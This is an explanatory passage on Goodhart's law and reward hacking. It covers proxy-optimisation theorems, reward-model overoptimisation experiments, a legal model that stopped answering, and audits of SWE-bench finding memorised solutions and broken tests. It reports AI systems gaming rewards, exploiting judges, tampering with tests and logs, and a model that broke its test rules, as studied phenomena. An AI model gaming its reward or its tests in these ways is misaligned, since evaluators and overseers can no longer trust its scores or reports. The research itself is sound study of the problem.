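On a fixed salary, she does as the school asks and gives 20 hours to each, for a benefit of 20. If the school adds a bonus for every hour on tested skills, however small, those hours pay more than hours on anything else, so she moves all her time there. She may even work 45 hours instead of 40, but the benefit is then √(45 × 0) = 0, so the school does best by offering no bonus.

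This result depends on the teacher doing useful work without a bonus. If she would do nothing for a fixed salary, the school would have to pay for something it can measure. It also depends on her being indifferent between the tasks and on the untested one being indispensable. When these conditions hold only partly, the best bonus is usually weak but not zero. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that pay rises in a straight line with the measure, that the worker dislikes risk and that measurement errors are normally distributed. With A as the measured task and B as the other, their formula can then be written as

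best bonus = (value of A − d × value of B) / (1 + k)

Each task's value is what an extra hour of it is worth to the employer, and d is the time on B that each extra hour on A displaces. The number k is larger when the measure is noisier, because a bonus then makes the worker's pay riskier and the employer has to compensate her for that. It is also larger when she is more averse to risk, and when extra effort on A quickly becomes more unpleasant. In this invented example, an hour on A is worth £10 and displaces half an hour on B.

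| Value of an hour on B | Best bonus per hour on A, exact measure (k = 0) | Best bonus, noisy measure (k = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10 | £5.71 |
| £6 | £7 | £4 |
| £20 | £0 | £0 |

In the middle row, the employer wants B and pays only for A. Kerr called this folly, but here no other bonus would serve the employer better. If B is worth more than £20 an hour, the employer should discourage A. If time spent on A makes B easier, d is negative and the employer should pay more for A than it would if B had no value.

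An employer can also try to reduce d. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can help to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to a colleague on a fixed wage, because a bonus for the measured tasks then can't draw time away from the others. Propper and colleagues found no apparent loss of emergency care under the waiting-time targets in English hospitals, so those targets may have worked partly because d was small. But in most workplaces nobody knows d, because finding it requires measuring B.

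### Attributes that compete for a budget

The teacher on a fixed salary does some of the unmeasured work anyway, but a machine that only maximises its proxy does such work only if it raises the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the human wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the robot raises it as far as the constraint allows.

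For example, let the goal be √a + √b, where a and b can total at most 10 and neither can be negative. Both start at 1. The proxy counts only a, and the robot takes from b only when it has nothing else left to use.

| a (the proxy) | b | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The goal rises while there are spare resources. Once a reaches 9, they run out, and each further gain in a reduces b. At that point a small amount of b is worth three times as much to the human as the same amount of a, because b is scarce and a is plentiful. The robot continues until b is gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. If some b remained, the robot could still convert it into a and raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

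The final value of 3.16 is worse than the peak but better than the start. How far the goal falls depends on how low b can go. Suppose b is a bank balance and the goal is √a + b. The goal again starts at 2, reaches 4 when a is 9, and ends at 3.16 if the balance can't go below zero. If the robot can overdraw the account by 2, a ends at 12 and the goal at 1.46, which is below the starting value. With an overdraft of 90, a reaches 100 and the goal falls to −80.

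Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of the goal, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every level and every incomplete proxy if, and only if, the states that are both possible and at least that good always form a bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

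That condition holds if extra amounts of each attribute are worth less and less, or take more and more resources to produce, in a sufficiently regular way. It fails if the goal is a + b. The goal then rises from 2 to 10 as the robot uses the spare resources, and stays at 10 however much b the robot trades for a. The theorem doesn't depend on the robot's algorithm, but it does require losses in the omitted attribute to become serious before that attribute reaches its minimum. The losses don't have to be unlimited for the goal to have a turning point, since it has one in the first example, where b stops at 0.

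Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Five of each would give a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and, if the floors are at zero, none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The simulation started with high diversity and well-being. The total eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

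### Holding b fixed or changing the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. If b has to stay at 1, the robot stops with a at 9 and the goal at 4. This is safe, but the goal could reach 4.47 with a and b both at 5. The robot would also need to know everything it must leave alone, and that list is probably long and partly unknown.

The human can also change the proxy along the way. When a is 9 and b is 1, the human could switch to a proxy that counts only b. The goal then rises from 4 to 4.47 as resources move from a to b, but falls to 3.16 if nobody changes the proxy again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small steps improve the goal if the proxy always counts the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The human has to check often enough to keep up with the robot, and the robot must not interfere with the human's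 ability to change the proxy.

This guarantee also assumes the robot is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices more of the omitted attributes than it needs to. Without this assumption, the robot could destroy a large amount of b for a tiny gain in a, and the human's safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. The robot trades only between the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, and holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state if the goal has diminishing returns and the constraint is convex.

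These remedies require much of the knowledge whose absence caused the problem. In the recommendation example, the designers leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, but once well-being becomes scarce, the remedy requires them to add it to the proxy. Updating a proxy works well when designers can measure each attribute with some effort but can't track all of them at once. It doesn't help with an attribute that nobody can measure or has thought of.

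### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise, without assuming a budget or diminishing returns. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. An **AI policy** is the system's rule for choosing actions, which can involve chance, such as turning left 30 per cent of the time. A policy's return is the expected total of the rewards it earns, usually with less weight on later ones. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward represents the goal.

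A proxy and a true reward are **hackable** if some AI policy A has a higher proxy return than another policy B but a lower true return. If no such pair exists, they are **unhackable**, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

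| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Choice that the proxy misranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the first row because no single room is worth less than the kitchen, but it is no longer harmless when the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while policy B never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time. Neither cleans the bedroom. The proxy return is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, but the true return is 1.5 for A and 0.6 for B.

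The same thing happens with almost any proxy. A return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the system takes that action in that state, so it is a linear function of those frequencies. If the available policies allow every small change in the frequencies, the system can gain a little of something the proxy overvalues while giving up a lot of something it undervalues, unless exactly the same changes increase both the proxy and the true reward.

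Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all AI policies that may use chance, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Doubling every reward produces an unhackable proxy of the first kind, but writing it down requires already knowing the goal. The theorem also applies to any smaller set that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all its close neighbours. This includes the set of policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy and the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

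A finite list of AI policies is different because one can gradually change the true reward until two policies with different returns have equal returns, and stop before any pair reverses. This gives a less detailed proxy that never reverses the order of any two policies on the list. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a proxy always exists if at least two policies on the list differ in what they do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by requiring that the frequencies of the different policies not all lie on one straight line. If the list has only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, and treating them as equal makes it useless.

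These models have a finite number of policies that don't use chance, so restricting a system to those policies would ensure that a safe proxy exists. But the designer still wouldn't know which proxy is safe, because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer couldn't specify.

The definition is also very strict, because it counts any misranking, however small or unlikely to come up in training. In the cleaning example, a robot that starts by cleaning each room half the time has a true return of 1.5. If it maximises the proxy that omits the kitchen, it cleans the attic and the bedroom every time and gets at least 2. Fully optimising the proxy therefore raises the true return, even though the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest ignoring small errors or weighting each one by how likely it is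 to occur. They still recommend that developers validate a system trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

### A correct reward with a wrong picture of the world

A system can misrank policies even if its reward is perfect. Many systems plan with a **world model**, an approximation of how the world responds to their actions. A delivery system whose reward matches exactly what its owner wants can still choose the worse of two routes if its model underestimates the traffic on that route. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two AI policies.

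The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly to world models, because returns are linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of how the world behaves, where an error at one step affects everything that follows. The paper therefore compares how the return under the model and the return in reality change as the AI policy changes slightly. If some small change raises the first and lowers the second, the model ranks those two policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists at any policy, the two returns rank all policies identically. This argument covers rewards and world models together, and includes the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case.

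For world models, there is no general guarantee that a useful unexploitable model exists, even with a finite list of policies. The paper gives a weaker guarantee by deriving a planning horizon within which the system's errors stay inside a chosen tolerance, since they have less time to build up when it doesn't plan too far ahead. All these results, like those of Skalse and colleagues, assume a finite number of states and actions.

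### Where the goal turns down

A developer who knows that a proxy is hackable knows that a misranking exists, but not when training will reach it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. A two-dimensional example is enough to show the idea.

Suppose a system spends up to 10 hours on two tasks, x hours on one and y on the other. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is x + 2y, so the proxy includes both tasks but weights them wrongly. The system starts with 2 hours on each task and always adjusts x and y in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

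| Stage | x | y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs out of spare hours | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first the system adds two hours of x for every hour of y, and both the proxy and the goal rise. When it reaches the 10-hour limit, it can't keep adding both, so it moves along the limit by replacing hours of y with hours of x. Each hour it replaces raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the goal by 1. Unlike the example with square roots, this one has no diminishing returns, and the goal starts to fall because the system changes direction.

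In reinforcement learning, the axes are the frequencies with which the system takes each action in each state. The possible combinations form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that doesn't use chance. The proxy and the goal are each a direction in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, performance on the goal improves at first. When training reaches a face, it turns to move along that face, and the new direction may reduce performance on the goal. Each turn adds another chance of this, so the risk grows as training continues. The risk is lower when the angle between the proxy and the goal is small.

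Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly, so Karwowski and colleagues tested the prediction in small artificial environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff edge, branching trees and networks of randomly connected states. In each, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies by blending it with another random reward. They trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. Performance on the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

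This shows that a turning point can occur without a carefully chosen example, but isn't inevitable. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on which environments and rewards the researchers sampled, so it shouldn't be read as the risk for a real system. Real designers choose their proxies more carefully than by sampling at random, but they also use them in much more complicated settings.

### What it costs to stop early

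If the goal turns down only after a change of direction, a developer could stop training in time. Karwowski and colleagues worked out a rule for this. The developer doesn't need to know the goal, but does need an upper bound θ (theta) on the angle between it and the proxy. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gained / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

The distance is measured in the space of frequencies, and the length is that of the arrow representing the proxy. In the example, this arrow is (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24 and makes an angle of 36.9 degrees with the goal. If the developer uses this angle as the bound, the threshold is the sine of the angle times the length, 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. The system gains 2.24 of proxy per unit of distance on the first stretch, but only 0.71 along the limit. That is below the threshold, so the rule stops the system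 at 6 and 4, which is the peak.

The rule works because of a theorem that, for pairs of AI policies, performance on some possible goal within the angle θ falls exactly when the proxy gained per unit of distance is below the threshold. The developer can't tell which of these goals is the true one, so the rule stops as soon as performance on any of them would fall.

This caution can stop optimisation too early. Suppose the true goal is 3x + y, which is only 8.1 degrees from the proxy, but the developer uses the bound of 36.9 degrees. Optimisation then stops at a goal value of 22, although continuing would have raised it to 30. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the goal.

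The guarantee fails if the bound is too small. With a bound of 10 degrees in the original example, the threshold drops to 0.39, training continues to the end, and the goal falls to 10, as it would without any rule. Calculating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements of the true reward.

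*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimisation. The stopping rule doesn't contradict this, because it depends on a reliable bound on the angle. Such a bound may be easy to find in a small grid. For a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general, finding one would require a way to measure how far the reward is from those preferences, including in situations nobody has yet encountered.

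### Guarantees based on correlation

People usually choose a proxy because it works under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a **base policy**, such as the way people already drive, and requires the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a system trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the system that divides 10 hours between two tasks isn't reward hacking, because its goal value rose from 6 to 10.

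The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure the gains in true reward and in proxy over the base policy in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained system has moved from the base policy. If P is how often the trained system takes an action in a state, and Q is how often the base policy does, then χ² is the sum of P²/Q over all states and actions, minus 1.

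Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this bound. In standard units, any true reward with correlation r can be split into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is unrelated to the proxy. The developer knows nothing else about the remainder. Liu and colleagues therefore work out the most harmful remainder for each AI policy, and train the system to do as well as possible against it. The bound becomes

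true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the two bounds are as follows.

| χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The newer bound is much better when the system changes its behaviour only as much as the proxy gain requires. When the behaviour changes more than that, the two bounds are nearly the same, and at a χ² of 4 neither rules out a loss.

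Both guarantees require the developer to know the correlation, and they apply only if the system never takes an action that the base policy never takes. The correlation gives no information about such actions, so their true reward could be anything. A χ² penalty discourages them much more strongly than the KL penalty that developers of language models usually apply. In the earlier example of a jackpot answer that becomes a billion times as common, the KL divergence is only 0.020 nats, but χ² is about a million.

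Developers usually base the penalty on changes in the probabilities of actions in each state, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, a system gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how often the system reaches each state.

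They tested this in several simulations, including one with a language model. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, and in the diabetes simulation, it puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

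| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three. With the penalty on states and actions, the same proxies produced better results than the base policy. These figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they chose by true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

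Liu and colleagues report that their method has better worst-case returns than this one across five environments, which is unsurprising because their method maximises the worst case. Their finding that it also does better on average over a wide range of correlations is more informative.

A penalty for deviating from the base policy also blocks improvements that require deviating from it. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the penalised system improved about 85 per cent as much as a system trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it improved only 11 per cent as much.

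## What happens when AI systems are trained and judged on proxies

Researchers can calculate the true reward in a traffic simulation and compare it with the proxy, but nobody can calculate the quality of an essay or a piece of legal advice. Developers therefore train language models on scores that stand in for human judgement, and compare the finished models on tests that do the same. Since 2022, researchers have measured how far they can raise such scores before quality falls. They have also found faults in widely used tests, and in 2026 one model broke the rules of its tests so often that its evaluators could not say how capable it was.

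### Scores in place of people

A reward model learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a model that gives each answer a score r, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores two points more, 88 per cent. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers that nobody has read.

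Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI judges and automatic checkers. An AI judge is a second language model that reads an answer and scores it. An automatic checker is a program that, for example, runs tests on a piece of code or compares the result of a maths problem with the correct one. Checkers avoid the inconsistency and personal taste of human judgments, but they check only a small part of an answer. If a checker compares only final results, a model that guesses the right number and invents a derivation gets full marks.

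An AI judge can pass failed attempts when it cannot check the outcome. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge read transcripts of simulated customer-service tasks without access to the database that recorded what had happened. With general marking instructions, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts. With instructions developed from attempts whose outcomes the researchers knew, it passed 11.5 per cent. That is a third fewer, a difference of only three attempts, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many.

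*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), classifies reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model may add features that usually accompany good answers, such as length or politeness, or take shortcuts that a checker of final answers can't detect. It may also exploit a judge's biases or tamper with the tests and logs. The survey calls reward hacking the inevitable result of reducing complicated human aims to a simple score and optimising it. Even if this is right, a developer needs to know how much optimisation it takes before reward hacking occurs.

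### The gold reward model

Answering that question with human judges would be very expensive, because people would have to compare new answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each of them. The small model's score is the proxy M, and the gold score is the goal G.

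They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In **best-of-n sampling**, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is selection, and leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n sampling is

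KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As the pressure grew, the gold score first rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficients α and β have to be fitted for each reward model. A larger α makes the early rise steeper, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. The table shows the best-of-n curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

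| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Sampling ten answers gives 72 per cent of the possible improvement. With 60,000 answers, the result is 7 per cent below the peak but still much better than with a single answer. In this example, sampling too many answers mostly wastes computing time.

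Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size. With α fixed at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7 nats to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

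A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also no larger, which suggests that it exploited the proxy no more than the smaller model did. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but the comparison covers only two model sizes.

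A KL penalty did not help either, except by stopping the optimisation earlier. At any given divergence, the penalised models had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised models but no measurably higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

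### Why the gold score fell

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model could explain why the gold score rose less than the proxy, but not why it eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation keeps lengthening answers after they have stopped improving. In other experiments at OpenAI, trained models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

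The paper's experiments don't separate this explanation from the others. The reward model may also have ignored something the gold model valued, which would make the decline a case of omission. Very large errors might have been common enough to cause it, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested. Gao and colleagues rule out only deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because they considered their language models too weak for it. They warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of it.

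If unfamiliar answers are the problem, collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them should help. According to the formula, covering the distance d in k equal rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold score if the coefficients stay the same. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.2 and four rounds give 4.0. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula cannot hold for very short rounds.

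The experiment's main weakness is that it makes the goal measurable by replacing it with another proxy, the gold model. The gold model and the small reward models all belonged to the same family of language models, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. If so, the experiment understates how far a reward model can depart from human judgement. The gold model also had none of the inconsistency of human judges.

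People can also approve of something that isn't what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback earned approval by appearing to grasp a ball without doing so. An experiment that treats the gold score as correct by definition can't detect this kind of failure.

### More comparisons and a higher peak

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with newer models. Their theory treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. However a developer uses the comparisons, the improvement in the average gold score is then at most

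σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pC))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, C is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and the developer has 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. Allowing a divergence above 7.6 nats doesn't raise the limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations and a divergence of up to 9.9 nats can be worthwhile.

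The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on new prompts. This score kept rising with more data, roughly in line with the square root of log C. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, though one based on log C explained 99.0 per cent. The relationship also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

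Here, optimizing harder against a better proxy kept improving performance on the goal, but slowly. On the fitted curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer pursuing a real goal can't do. They sampled at most 8,192 answers per prompt, so if the gold score was still rising then, they would have counted its last value as the peak. Their gold model is also itself a reward model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

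In the theory, the gold score levels off instead of falling, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score from the comparisons. Relying on it too heavily can waste effort but can't make the average answer worse. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from their errors. Limited information alone doesn't make the decline inevitable, although the survey's argument about reducing human aims to a score might suggest that it does. Aouad and colleagues cite other work in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced the harm.

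### A legal model that stopped answering

The reward models in these experiments contained a good deal of information about the goal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a reward with almost none. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about law. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the text, but not on whether the answer was right. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

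During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
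| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so random guessing and never answering both average zero. Because the original model was only a little better than guessing, its true reward started near zero and stayed there during training, which hid the fact that the model was ceasing to answer. For anyone who wanted an answer, the fall from 50 to 7 per cent is more informative than the true reward.

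The main cause was response length. Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so an answer placed at the end was likely to be cut off.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot converts everything the proxy omits into what the proxy counts. Here the 256 tokens are the budget, and the answer line is the omitted attribute. Sahoo and Shenk also claim to prove that not answering is the optimal response to such a reward, but their argument shows only that the reward gives the model no reason to answer. A long response with an answer gets the same reward as an equally long one without, unless the answer and the rest of the response compete for space.

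Unlike in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the goal showed no sign of improving first. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. A monitor needs information that the reward lacks, but the separate score that Sahoo and Shenk designed to warn them when a response merely looked lawyerly depended almost entirely on length. After training, it was close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it was no use as a warning.

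The experiment can't show whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or reached the output limit before it could answer. Testing the same trained model with a higher limit would settle this, but Sahoo and Shenk have not done so. It is also unclear whether the model kept its legal ability. The 65.7 per cent is based on about 35 answers, and on the smaller set only one of five answers was correct. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once, on a reward designed to fail. The result clearly demonstrates omission, but it is weak evidence of how often omission happens with rewards that developers intend to work.

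### Benchmarks with public solutions

Developers also rely on proxies when they compare finished models. A **benchmark** is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and a high score on a well-known one is a selling point. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024, has 500 tasks drawn from real problems in open-source software. For each task, the model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that were hidden from the model.

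By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. The tests for one task, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

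The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI had picked as most likely to be faulty, not to the whole benchmark. The tasks found to be faulty number 82, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models were already close to what an honest solver could expect.

A model can go beyond that limit by guessing the missing details or by remembering them. The original solutions are public, and models train on large amounts of public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce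 parts of the original solutions or descriptions for some tasks, sometimes word for word.

Overstrict tests lower a model's score by failing good solutions, while memory of the original solutions raises it by helping the model pass those same tests. A model that writes correct code in its own way can therefore score lower than one that has seen the original. Success on these items is weak evidence of ability in the rest of the subject, as it was when the contractors in Texarkana taught the questions on the final test. The contractors did it for money, but OpenAI doesn't accuse any developer of deliberately training on the solutions.

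The audit doesn't show how much of any score came from memory. GPT-5 had the solutions and up to 15 turns to get them out of the other models, so its success proves that those models contained the information, but they may not use it in an ordinary test. OpenAI says that models did better on problems they had seen but gives no figures. The audit also can't show that the benchmark went wrong because it became a target, since the code was already public and models would probably have learned some of it even if nobody had cared about the scores.

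OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which memorised solutions seemed much rarer. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated review supervised by researchers had found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers had found 249.

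A score of 80.3 per cent means that the best model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the lower count. Some of these passes were probably undeserved, because the engineers judged that the tests for 9.4 per cent of tasks would accept an incomplete solution. Others may have come from guessing requirements that the description left out, which takes some skill, but the total doesn't show how many passes were of each kind.

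OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. A model that gained 20 points at that stage had probably become better at fixing software, because many sound tasks were still unsolved. As models solved those, flawed and memorised tasks made up a growing share of the remaining tasks, and differences of a few points between the best models then depended more on those tasks than on programming ability.

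### Counting rule-breaking as success or failure

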